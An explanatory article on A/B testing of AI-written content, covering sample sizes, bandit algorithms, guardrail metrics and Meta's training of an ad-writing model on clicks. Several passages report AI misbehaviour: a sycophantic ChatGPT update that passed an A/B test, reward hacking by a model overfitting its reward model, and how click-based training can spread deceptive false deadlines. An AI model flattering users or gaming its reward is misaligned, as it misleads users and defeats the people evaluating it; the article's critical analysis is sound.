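# A/B testing of generated content and how it selects for engagement over user wellbeing

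## What an A/B test is and what generated content changes

An A/B test is an experiment in which a company randomly assigns users to two or more versions of something, such as an email, a web page or a chatbot, and compares an outcome between the groups. Each version is called a variant, and the users who keep the existing version are the control group. Companies use A/B tests to choose the wording of advertisements, the order of posts in a social media feed, the colour of links and, more recently, the behaviour of chatbots. They usually keep the variant that scores best on a measure of use or sales, such as clicks, purchases or the number of days people return. Language models, the AI systems that produce text, can now write the variants, and some companies train the models on the results. Most tests do not measure whether the winning variant is also good for the people who receive it.

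### How random assignment shows cause

Suppose a company runs a language-learning app and emails a reminder to learners who have not practised by the evening. The current subject line is "Your next Spanish lesson is ready", and the company wants to test "Your streak ends at midnight" against it. Its software randomly assigns 10,000 learners to receive the old line (the control group) and 10,000 to receive the new one. In the control group 400 people click, a click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times the item was shown) of 4.0%. In the other group 480 click, or 4.8%. The new line's lift, or relative increase in click-through rate, is 20%. Two identical emails would produce a gap this wide by chance in fewer than one test in a hundred.

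The company can conclude that the wording caused the extra clicks because the wording is the only systematic difference between the two groups. The coin toss divides keen and bored learners, people with exams next week and people on holiday almost equally between the groups, along with traits that nobody recorded. Both emails go out on the same evening, so a football final or a network failure affects both groups.

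Without random assignment, the same numbers would be weak evidence of cause and effect. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2020 textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, gives an example from Microsoft's Office 365. Subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. Heavy users run into more errors and are also the least likely to leave, so the correlation doesn't show that crashes keep customers.

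The assignment has to be stable as well as random. Software normally computes a random-looking number from each user's identifier and uses it to pick the variant, so a person sees the same version on every visit. One group's treatment must also not affect the other group. If the language app ranks friends against each other, a learner who returns because of the new email may prompt a friend in the control group to practise too, which would make the measured difference between the groups wrong.

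Some A/B tests assign versions to units smaller than a person. Khan Academy, an education non-profit, tests versions of its AI tutor Khanmigo on live traffic. Most of these tests assign the version by conversation, according to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), so one pupil may get version A in one conversation and version B in the next. This gives Khan Academy more independent data points, but no one can trace an outcome for the pupil as a whole, such as how they feel about mathematics after a term, to either version. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, note the same limit for websites that randomise by page.

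### The numbers that decide a test

Clicks on the reminder are a form of engagement, which means recorded use such as clicks, time spent, messages sent and days returned. A conversion is an action the company wants from a user, such as a purchase, a subscription or a donation. For the language app, it might be paying for the full course. A plain two-variant test with this kind of metric is the most common design in the research literature, according to the systematic review *A/B Testing* (2023). A multivariate test varies several elements at once, such as headline, image and button, and estimates the effect of each.

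The success metric is the number used to decide which variant wins. Practitioners call a carefully built one the overall evaluation criterion. It has to change within the week or two that a test lasts, and the company needs reason to believe that improving it leads to what the company wants in the long run. Profit fails the second requirement because raising prices increases profit at once but loses customers later. A large staff can spend years working to improve one success metric. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, several hundred people had the task of raising a single metric by 2% a year, according to the textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*.

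A guardrail metric is a number that must not get worse by more than a set amount, regardless of the success metric. For the language app, the limit might be a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the share of learners who unsubscribe from reminders. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a case from Bing in which user metrics served as guardrails. The team added extra links to advertisements, and revenue rose, but measures of user experience and page speed got worse, probably because the ads took up more of the page. The team then reduced the average number of ads per search to offset the extra space. Revenue still rose by tens of millions of dollars a year, with no net effect on users.

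A holdout is a control group from which the company withholds a change after everyone else has received it, to measure long-run effects. These can be smaller than the early effects. Pinterest tracked the effect of badges, the small markers on an app's icon, for more than a year, and the gain in daily users fell from 7% to 2.5%. This example comes from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which records a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. This suggests that short tests are usually a good guide to the company's own goals. But the long-run outcome in such comparisons is normally continued use or revenue, which doesn't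 measure how users fared.

Wellbeing is how well a user's life is going. Researchers measure it by reported mood or life satisfaction, by clinical signs, or by what the user endorses on reflection. It often rises and falls with engagement, because people tend to come back to things that help or please them, and a learner who is making progress opens the app more. But if two people click on "Your streak ends at midnight", each adds one click to the total, even if one practises for twenty minutes and is glad of the nudge while the other gets out of bed, taps through the shortest exercise to save the streak, and resents it.

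*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop whose participants came mainly from large platforms. Social media feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement bring people back more than chronological feeds do, and the difference lasts for months or years, which suggests that many users get something they want. But many participants had also found that posts with high predicted engagement scored lower on quality. Changes to ranking typically moved general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a twentieth of the ordinary spread between people) after one to six months, which is usually too little to detect. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove platforms have no effect on wellbeing. Two weeks of test data often show clearly how a change affects clicks but very rarely how it affects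 wellbeing, so teams decide based on clicks even when nobody thinks clicks matter more.

### From a few tests to hundreds of thousands

Controlled comparison is much older than the web. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave different remedies to sailors with scurvy, and those who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. Online testing grew quickly with the internet businesses of the late 1990s (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022, *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*). Software made these tests easy to run, because a company could change a page for half its visitors and log what they did.

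A 2012 test at Bing shows why companies adopted A/B testing. An employee had suggested lengthening ad headlines by joining them to the line of text below. Nobody picked the idea out as a good one, and it sat in a backlog for more than six months until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Within hours, suspiciously high revenue set off an alarm. The 12% gain turned out to be real and was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

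The number of experiments has grown steeply since then. Gupta, Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2019 that thirteen organisations represented at a 2018 summit on online experiments had together tested more than 100,000 treatments in the year before the summit. By 2020, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft each ran more than 20,000 experiments a year, according to Kohavi and colleagues. Sigerson and colleagues collected more recent figures of about 100,000 a year for Microsoft (published in 2025) and "hundreds of thousands" for Meta (2024). They put the usual range for platforms with over ten million monthly users at 10,000 to more than 100,000. The upward trend is clear, although these counts are not strictly comparable because one experiment can include several treatments and companies differ in what they count.

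Smaller companies have followed the same path. Spotify's *Coming Soon* reports that the music service ran fewer than 20 priority experiments a year in the early 2010s and reached hundreds after building its first testing platform. More recently, according to Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, over 58 teams ran 520 experiments in one year on the mobile app's home screen alone. At that pace senior staff cannot judge each change on its merits, so they set the metrics and rules that determine most of the decisions.

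### What language models change

Most ideas fail when companies test them. Only a third of those tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. At Google and Bing, where years of testing have used up the easy gains, success rates are about 10–20% on some measures. In the two divisions that run most of Spotify's experiments, about 12% of experiments produce a winner. Testing more variants raises the chance of finding one that works, but the labour of making them used to limit the number. Google could test 41 shades of blue on its results pages because a program can easily generate shades of a colour. Programs could not generate good sentences that way, so a copywriter had to write each one and would perhaps offer five.

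A language model can write a hundred subject lines in a minute for almost nothing, so the number of users limits how many can be tested. If the language app spreads its 20,000 learners over 100 subject lines, each line reaches 200 people and gets about eight clicks, far too few to tell a rate of 4.0% from one of 4.8%. Companies can respond with a bandit algorithm, which keeps shifting users towards the best-performing variants while the test is running, or they can have another model predict which lines are worth trying. Even if the share of deceptive lines stays the same, a larger pool is more likely to contain one. Suppose that one subject line in forty relies on a false deadline. If the lines are independent of one another, a set of five will contain at least one false deadline about 12% of the time, and a set of a hundred about 92% of the time.

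Language models also make it practical to write for each group of users. An ordinary test picks the version with the best average result and shows it to everybody. A model can write one reminder for students, another for retired people and a third for those who have lapsed twice before, and the company can test each within its own group. Often this serves people better, since a reminder about exam dates is useful to a student and irrelevant to anyone else. But it can also select the message that anxious or compulsive users respond to most. Averages hide such cases. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Human review also gets harder, because twenty groups with fifty candidate wordings each make a thousand texts, more than a marketing team will read carefully.

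The third change is that companies can use the results to train the model that writes the content. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and the model is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training requires many scores, and collecting them from real users is too slow. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, on past results to predict the score a new text would earn, such as its chance of a click. They then use those predictions to train the writing model. Meta has used results of this kind to train a model that writes advertisements. A company can drop a manipulative subject line that won an ordinary test, but after a model is trained on such results, whatever made the line win can appear in everything the model writes, including messages no one has tested.

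### What a test selects for

A team running an A/B test keeps whatever raises the success metric, even if nobody intended how it does so. In an example from web search rather than generated text, Kohavi and Longbotham observe that a search engine's share of all queries is a terrible short-term criterion, because worse results make people search again, which raises the count. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bing deliberately degraded its results. Users put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A team that judged a short test by the number of queries could have shipped the worse engine in good faith.

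In slides from 2016, Kohavi draws a related lesson from Lind's work on scurvy: experiments "tell you which variant won, not why". The streak email may have won because it was clearer, because it was a useful reminder, or because it made people anxious about losing something. Any of these could produce the same 480 clicks against 400. A copywriter who sets out to make readers anxious knows it, and a colleague can object. When a model has written the line, there may be no such intention to find. Sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests, can pass an A/B test in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had done well in its A/B test but turned out to be sycophantic.

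## How to set up a test of many variants and pick a winner

The company with the language-learning app now wants to test a banner that offers its paid course to users of its free lessons. About 2% of users who see the current banner click it, and a language model can write as many alternatives as the team wants. The team chooses a success metric and guardrails, generates and filters the variants, assigns users to them, waits for enough data, decides, and rolls out the winner. It should settle the metrics and the decision rule before any user sees a variant, because a team that looks at the results first can nearly always find some metric on which its favourite did well.

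### Choosing the success metric and guardrails

A success metric has to respond during the test and lead to the long-term results the company wants. In *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) also require it to be sensitive, meaning that a real improvement changes it enough to detect.

Clicks on the banner are a fairly sensitive metric and easy to measure, because the software logs them within seconds for every person in the test. Purchases are rarer and come later. Revenue per user is noisier still, because one customer who buys subscriptions for a whole school can raise a group's average by chance. Kohavi and Longbotham therefore suggest the share of visitors who buy as a more sensitive metric than revenue per user. They add that a two-week test with 100,000 users may detect a 1% change in one metric but only a 3% change in another.

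More clicks may not lead to anything the company wants. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) point out that a team can easily raise clicks on a feature by highlighting it or making it larger, but that this often only draws clicks away from the rest of the page. For a search engine, they prefer sessions per user, which measures how often people come back, though even Bing doesn't have enough traffic to measure small changes in it.

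Wellbeing is harder to use than either. Learners take weeks or months to find out whether the paid course was worth the money. The company has to ask them, most don't answer, and one banner probably changes the answers very little. The requirement about long-term results doesn't help much, because companies normally think of their own results, such as subscriptions and revenue. The company can use old tests to see how clicks relate to later subscriptions, but it may have no data on whether contented learners stay subscribed for longer.

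Guardrails are meant to catch what the success metric misses. *Introduction and Motivation* notes that a company that judged variants only by revenue could end up plastering its site with ads. Revenue can also be badly misleading, as Kohavi and colleagues report that when a bug at Bing gave users very poor search results, queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue rose too. In Bing's test of extra ad links, a design that raised revenue did not pass the guardrails until the team showed fewer ads per search.

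A team can also combine its metrics into one weighted score, as Bing does with revenue and user-experience metrics. A weighted score and a guardrail can lead to different winners. If a 1% change in revenue counts as much as a 1% change in return visits, a variant that gains 3% in revenue and loses 1% in visits wins on the weighted score. A guardrail that allows a loss of at most 0.5% in visits would rule it out, regardless of the revenue gain.

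The team picks clicks as the success metric for the banner. Its guardrail is the share of learners who switch off all offers, which is now 0.5% and may rise by no more than 0.1 percentage points. This guardrail detects annoyance but would not detect learners who buy a course they never use.

### Generating and filtering variants

The team gives the language model the facts it may use, such as the price, the course contents and the true end date of any discount, along with a list of claims it must not make. If the team asks for 200 headlines, many will be near-copies. Testing both "Learn Spanish faster" and "Learn Spanish more quickly" uses up test users and teaches the team almost nothing. The team removes the near-copies, then checks each factual claim and throws out false deadlines, invented scarcity and wording that shames people for declining. A second model can do the first round of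 checks, but a person should read the shortlist.

The company has to filter out unacceptable variants before the test. A variant with a false deadline may well win, and by then the company has already deceived thousands of people. It is also easier to reject a headline before it has results than after it has shown a 10% lift and someone has forecast the revenue.

The shortlist has four headlines, and the designer adds three images and two buttons. A multivariate test of every combination has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 banners. Each headline appears in six of them, so the team can compare headlines by pooling everyone who saw each one. It can do the same for images and buttons, so the test doesn't need 24 times the users of a single variant. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010) mention that companies vary font choice, size and colour together in this way.

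Pooling works well if each element has roughly the same effect whatever surrounds it, but sometimes elements interact. On a banner for a course, neither the headline "Your next lesson is ready" nor the button "Continue" is misleading on its own. Together they could win many clicks from learners who think they are opening a free lesson. A reviewer who approves headlines and buttons on separate lists would miss this, so the filter has to cover the finished banners. Reviewing 24 banners is manageable, but 20 headlines, 10 images and 5 buttons would produce 1,000.

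### Assigning users

Kohavi and Longbotham advise starting with a small percentage of users to catch serious errors and then moving to the full split. For two variants, an equal split gives the most precise comparison. With more than two, a larger control group improves precision because the team compares every variant with it.

The team should then check that the groups have the planned sizes. If the plan was an even split and one group is clearly larger, something has probably gone wrong with the assignment or the logging, and the people missing from one group may differ from the rest. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the Wikimedia Foundation, which raises money for Wikipedia. Rounding the corners of the donation box seemed to have an effect of −15%. Staff thought this implausible and asked an outside statistician, who found that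 a bug had made the treatment group's share of the data drift between 50% and 100%.

Tests on advertising platforms need particular care. Google Ads shows each advertisement to the people it predicts are most likely to click, so two versions can reach different kinds of people. In one published comparison that Kohavi and colleagues examined, a curved design received 65,495 views and an angular one 83,331, although the planned split was even. A difference in clicks between such groups may come entirely from the audience rather than the design.

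### Waiting for enough data

Even two identical banners will get slightly different numbers of clicks by chance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the variants really performed the same. Most teams call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%.

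A common rule gives the number of users each group needs to reach that target:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the usual rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, both as proportions. For the banner, p is 0.02. A 5% relative lift would take the rate from 2.0% to 2.1%, so d is 0.001. The rule gives 16 × 0.02 × 0.98/0.001² ≈ 314,000 users per group.

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) shows where the 16 comes from. The measured difference between two groups varies by chance, and its typical error, called the standard error, is √(2p(1 − p)/n). A result is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the measured difference to be significant 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives n = 15.7p(1 − p)/d², and practitioners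 round the 15.7 up to 16.

Because d is squared, halving the lift you want to detect quadruples the number of users.

| Outcome | Usual rate | Lift to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the banner | 2% | 10% | 78,400 |
| Clicks on the banner | 2% | 5% | 313,600 |
| Clicks on the banner | 2% | 1% | 7.8 million |
| Purchases | 0.2% | 5% | 3.2 million |

These numbers are why teams settle for clicks even when they care more about purchases. They are also discouraging for anyone hoping to find small gains, since Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues put typical lifts at large companies below 1%.

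The same rule works for survey scores if d is measured in standard deviations between people, which gives n = 16/d². Detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations in wellbeing takes 6,400 answers per group, but changes to the ranking of whole social media feeds typically have smaller effects, and a banner presumably does far less. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations takes 160,000 answers per group. If one user in fifty answers the survey, the company needs eight million users in each group, and this assumes that the people who answer are like those who don't.

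Suppose 50,000 new people see the banner each day. Comparing two banners takes 627,200 people, or about 13 days, which the team should round up to two full weeks because people behave differently at weekends. The multivariate test needs about 314,000 people for each of the four headlines, or 1.25 million in all, which takes 25 days. Each of the 24 finished banners then has about 52,000 viewers, enough to detect a 12% lift between two of them, but not a 5% lift. To compare the finished banners at the original precision, the team would need 7.5 million people and five months.

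Many published tests fall far short of these numbers. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer discuss a case study that announced a 337% rise in conversions based on 3 conversions among 82 visitors in one group and 12 among 75 in the other. By the rule, detecting a 10% lift would have taken 41,642 visitors per group.

The team also has to avoid stopping the test as soon as the banner is ahead. Each look at the results is another chance for random variation to pass the significance threshold. If each look has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten evenly spaced looks have about a 19% chance of producing at least one. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) lists stopping early and extending a test that has not yet given the hoped-for result as very common mistakes at Microsoft. A team can still stop early if a variant is doing serious harm. To declare a winner early, it needs statistical methods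 that correct for the repeated looks.

### Shifting users with a bandit algorithm

In an ordinary test, half the users keep getting the weaker banner until the end. A bandit algorithm reduces this cost. Thompson sampling, one of the best-known methods, works like this:

1. For each variant, the software counts the views that led to a click and the views that did not.
2. It turns the counts into a range of plausible click-through rates, with a probability for each. The usual choice is a beta distribution whose two parameters are clicks plus one and non-clicks plus one. The range is wide at first and narrows as views accumulate.
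3. When a user arrives, the software draws one random rate from each variant's range and shows the variant with the highest draw.
4. It records whether the user clicked, updates the counts and repeats the process for the next user.

Suppose banner A has 20 clicks in 1,000 views and banner B has 30 in 1,000. The plausible rates centre on about 2.1% for A and 3.1% for B, but the ranges overlap. For one user the algorithm might draw 2.3% for A and 2.9% for B, and show B. For another it might draw 2.7% for A and 2.5% for B, and show A. B has the higher draw for about 92% of users. An ordinary test on the same data would be inconclusive, with a p-value of about 0.15. The algorithm favours B on this weak evidence but still shows A to about 8% of users in case the early results were luck.

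This suits a short campaign with many generated headlines, where the company mainly wants clicks now and has less need for a precise estimate. But the speed depends on fast feedback. A click updates the counts in seconds, while a refund request or a survey answer expressing regret may arrive three weeks later, after the algorithm has moved nearly everyone to the leading variant. The losing variants also get too few users for the team to learn much about their effect on guardrail metrics.

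The choice of reward matters as much as it does in an ordinary test. In 2004 Amazon had a system that automatically tested content for its home page and showed the better performers more often. An offer for the company's credit card kept winning the top slot although very few people clicked on it, because the few who did were so profitable (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Amazon then moved the offer to the shopping cart, where it showed customers what they would save on the items they were buying. The move increased annual profit by tens of millions of dollars.

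Shifting the split can also distort the totals, a problem known as Simpson's paradox. Say A and B each have 10,000 viewers on Friday, and A gets 400 clicks (4.0%) while B gets 420 (4.2%). The algorithm then gives B three quarters of Saturday's users, but people click less at weekends. A gets 100 clicks from 5,000 viewers (2.0%) and B gets 315 from 15,000 (2.1%). B did better on both days, yet its combined rate is 2.9% and A's is 3.3%, because most of B's viewers came on the slow day. The team has to compare the variants within each day and then combine the daily differences.

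### Deciding which variant won

The more variants a team tests, the more likely it is that one will look good by luck. Suppose 20 variants perform no differently from the control version, and each comparison has a 5% chance of producing a false winner. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false winner is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The usual 5% threshold covers false losses as well as false gains, so a team that uses it and looks only for gains has a 2.5% chance of a false winner per comparison and about a 40% chance of at least one across all 20. Sharing one control group among all the variants lowers these figures somewhat, because the comparisons are no longer independent.

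The simplest remedy, called a Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a variant needs a p-value below 0.0025. The 16 in the sample-size rule then becomes about 30, so the test needs nearly twice as many users per group. The same correction applies when a team tests one banner separately in 20 groups of users and looks for a group in which it worked.

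Even a single comparison is less certain than the 5% threshold suggests. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments and 10% of its ideas work, the success rate that Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer give for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. Tests with 80% power detect 80 of the 100 good ideas. Of the 900 ideas that do nothing, 2.5%, or about 22 or 23, win by chance, so about 22% of the announced winners are false. If the tests have only 20% power, more than half of the winners are false.

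The winner's measured lift is usually too high, because picking the variant with the highest result favors those that did well by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If 20 banners all have a true click-through rate of 2.0% and each is shown to 10,000 people, the highest measured rate will be about 2.26% on average, an apparent lift of 13% over the true rate.

Measured effects can be enormous in small tests. A 2023 study by Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that rounding the corners of web elements raised click-through by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three large websites with about 2 to 3 million users each. Click-through rose by 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Differences in the websites and buttons hardly explain a gap of two orders of magnitude.

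To avoid overestimating the winner's effect, a team can run it against the control group again with new users and use only the second result as its estimate. Bing does this whenever a key metric improves. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a Bing test that seemed to improve a measure of user satisfaction, with a p-value of 0.029, but the improvement disappeared when the team repeated the test with twice the traffic. A second test is especially worthwhile with generated variants because the first may have included hundreds of them.

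For the guardrail, the team should require that the largest plausible rise in the share of learners who switch off offers stay within the limit. The absence of a significant rise is not enough to show that the banner does no harm. With 10,000 people per group, the margin of error on this share is about 0.2 percentage points either way, so a measured change of zero would be compatible with a rise of 0.2 points, twice the limit. With 314,000 per group, the margin is about 0.035 points, and the same result would be reassuring. Dmitriev and colleagues give an example from the news site MSN.com, where page views showed no significant change but the test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more.

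### Rolling out the winner

A cautious team increases the winner's share of users in steps and checks the guardrail metrics at each step. Bing (2013) describes moving from a small experiment to about 10% of its users. After the full roll-out, a holdout group shows whether the lift lasts.

A variant's early gain often fades. Microsoft's Edge browser showed some users a tip that suggested adding a favourite site to the new-tab page. Clicks on the favourite sites rose by 2.07% over four weeks, but Dmitriev and colleagues report that the increase came entirely from the visit in which the tip appeared, with no significant change in later visits. They warn that features which win by catching attention can distract people from what they came to do and make them unhappier in the long run. A surprising headline can also win a two-week test through a brief rise in clicks.

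Complaints are also worth reading at this stage. When MSN in the United States began opening certain links in a new browser tab, 20% of all feedback messages on the first day were about the change, and most were negative. The share fell to 4% in the second week and 2% after that, while the gain in clicks persisted. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) treat the complaints as a reaction to novelty. That may be right, but people also stop writing in about things they still dislike. Part of the gain in clicks may also be an artefact, since Dmitriev and colleagues point out that opening a new tab makes click tracking more reliable, so the software records clicks it would otherwise have missed.

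### Automated pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Some companies have automated large parts of this process. *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Ran and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ByteDance built to write titles for search advertisements on Douyin, its Chinese video app. The system uses three language models. The first turns each advertisement into a list of numbers that represents its content. The second combines up to 500 advertisements a user has clicked on into a similar list that represents the user's interests. The third uses this second list, the original title and the product's selling points to write a new title.

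Writing a title for every pair of user and advertisement would cost too much, so ByteDance sorts its users into 256 groups with similar interests. The system then predicts which groups suit each advertisement and writes titles only for the best matches, between one and five groups depending on the method. Some titles name the audience, as in "a must-have for office workers". Others change the emphasis, so a title for users who seem to care about quality of life may call a product healthy and smart without mentioning that it is cheap.

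The system screens titles heavily for invented claims. To make training examples, ByteDance had a language model write titles for 2.6 million cases, and only about a quarter passed a check for fabricated information. The finished model's titles passed this check 75% of the time, up from 60% for the general-purpose model it was built on. Before a title goes live, a rule-based filter removes fabricated content, unsuitable numbers, locations and brands, and sensitive terms. The remaining titles then compete with the existing ones for each search.

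In the A/B test, the personalised titles raised the platform's advertiser score by 0.476% and a measure of the value of conversions to advertisers by 0.297%. Among advertisements where a personalised title won the selection, click-through rose by 1.789%. The control group already received some AI-written titles, so these gains come from personalisation on top of automated writing. Chen and colleagues argue that users benefit too, because they can tell sooner whether an advertisement fits their needs. That is plausible and consistent with the rise in conversion value, but the reported results cover only clicks and value to advertisers, not returns, complaints or satisfaction. The filters check whether a title is accurate and acceptable, so a true title that works because it reaches people prone to impulse buying would pass all of them.

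Feng, Dai and Gao (2025), in *A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing*, propose a single system that writes two versions and chooses which one to show each user. They report higher click-through rates than with a bandit algorithm. However, they tested the system on old logs of display advertisements, which cannot show how people would have reacted to newly written text.

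Other systems plan the experiments themselves. Researchers at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou and university colleagues developed A/B Agent, which proposes changes to how the app's shopping recommendations rank products. The system stores past experiments in a tree sorted by business area, setting, stage of the recommendation process and goal (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, *A/B Agent*, 2026). Given a new goal, it retrieves similar cases and writes a strategy with specific settings. After a live test, it compares the result with earlier rounds, either adjusts the settings or tries a different approach, and adds the outcome to the tree.

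The system scores each experiment by adding up the changes in the core metrics, each multiplied by a weight, and subtracting a penalty for every guardrail metric that fell. If sales (a core metric) rise by 3%, watch time (a guardrail) falls by 0.5%, both weights are 1 and the penalty factor is 2, the score is 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. A rise in a guardrail metric adds nothing to the score. The system also multiplies every change by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how certain the change is. This is prudent for sales because it discounts lucky gains, but not for guardrails, where it makes a possible harm count for less when the test has measured it poorly.

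A/B Agent ran five rounds in eight days, each on 10% of live traffic with a control group of the same size. The gain in the value of goods sold grew from 1.1% in the first round to 4.829% in the last. Human experts had spent 14 days and ten rounds on the same task and reached 2.679%. The system was clearly faster, but it is less certain that its strategy was better, because the plausible range for its gain (2.4% to 7.3%) overlaps widely with the range for the experts' (−0.2% to 5.6%). Each round also lasted only one or two days, too short to cover a weekly cycle or to see novelty wear off, and the 4.829% gain is the best of the five rounds.

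The guardrails were watch time, sales through live streams, and total sales and orders on the platform. Jiang and colleagues report gains on all four in the last round, but the plausible range for each includes zero, so small losses remain possible. None of the four measures whether shoppers were glad of what they bought, and a change that helped people find a product and leave the app sooner would score worse on watch time. Human experts check for risks to the system before each launch, but they do not alter the strategies or judge their benefits.

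## How test results are used to train the writing model

When the language-learning company picks the best of its 24 banners, the model that wrote them stays the same. If the team asks for another 24 next month, the new banners will be about as good on average as the first set. The company can instead use the test results to adjust the model, so that every banner the model writes from then on is more likely to earn clicks, including banners for courses that did not exist when the test ran.

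Training also makes the result harder to check. A trained model consists of billions of numbers, so the practical way to find out what changed is to generate many texts and look for patterns. A filter that catches false deadlines may miss new wordings with a similar effect.

### How Meta trained AdLlama on clicks

Text Generation, a tool for advertisers on Facebook, suggests new versions of an ad they have written. They choose up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that perform best. When the tool launched in November 2023, its language model had only learned to imitate a set of curated ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then trained a successor, AdLlama, on clicks.

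Meta started with old ads in which advertisers had tested several human-written texts with the same image, title and target audience. It kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, and matched them into about 7 million pairs. In each pair, one text had a higher click-through rate.

Meta used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives each text a score r. The gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that text A had the higher click-through rate:

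P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of winning, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until the texts that won tend to get the higher scores. Meta also tried training a model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, not much better than chance. Some of the errors come from noise in the clicks. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the better one gets more clicks only about 70% of the time, so even a perfect model would often seem wrong. The pairs may also be biased. The tool that tested the old texts was already shifting views towards the better performers, so two texts in a pair may have reached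 somewhat different people.

### The training objective

Meta then used reinforcement learning to train the ad-writing model against these scores. The training looks for the model π that gives the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀) − α × length(y)

Here x is the prompt with the original ad, y is the text the model writes in response, and π₀ is the model before this stage of training. The prompts came from a set of about 5.5 million human-written examples.

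The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score, and it is the only term that pushes the model towards clicks.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It is the average, over the texts the new model writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each text has become. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and a text that has become ten times more likely contributes 2.3 to the average. The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained only on ordinary ads, so its scores are unreliable for very different text. The number β sets how heavily drift counts.

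The last term counts the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the new text, and α sets the penalty for each one. Meta added it because the model tended to write longer and longer ads.

No term in the objective depends on whether the ad is true or whether the person who clicks is glad they did. The drift penalty gives some indirect protection by keeping the model close to the ads it wrote before, but how much depends on β. For texts of equal length, the best possible model under this objective multiplies the original probability of each text by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Suppose one in forty texts from the starting model contains a false deadline, and these texts score 0.5 higher than all the others, which corresponds to a 62% chance of winning a pair. If β is 0.25, the share of texts with false deadlines rises from 2.5% to 16%. If β is 0.1, it rises to 79%. These values are invented,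 and real training stops short of the optimum, but they show how a modest advantage in clicks can make a rare trick common in the model's ads.

Training for too long caused a different problem. After a certain number of steps, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant even though the reward model's scores kept rising. This is called overfitting to the reward model, or reward hacking. The writing model learns to produce outputs that score well because of the reward model's mistakes, instead of getting better at the real task. Meta saved copies of the model during training, then used a second reward model trained on different data and a small round of human comparisons to choose a copy from before the decline.

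### The ten-week advertising test

From February to April 2024, Meta compared AdLlama with an improved version of the imitation model. It randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to one model or the other, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a plausible range of about 0.7% to 13% for the increase, so AdLlama probably increased clicks, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

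Better wording may not explain the whole increase in clicks. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations (about 19.9 each, compared with 16.8) but no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, which could raise clicks even if the average text were no better.

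For the people who saw the ads, the test measured only views and clicks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, and they report nothing on refunds, complaints, hidden ads or satisfaction with what people bought. The design would also have made such effects hard to measure. A test of user outcomes would have to randomise viewers, but Meta randomised advertisers, so the same Facebook user could see ads from both groups and no group of users saw only AdLlama's ads.

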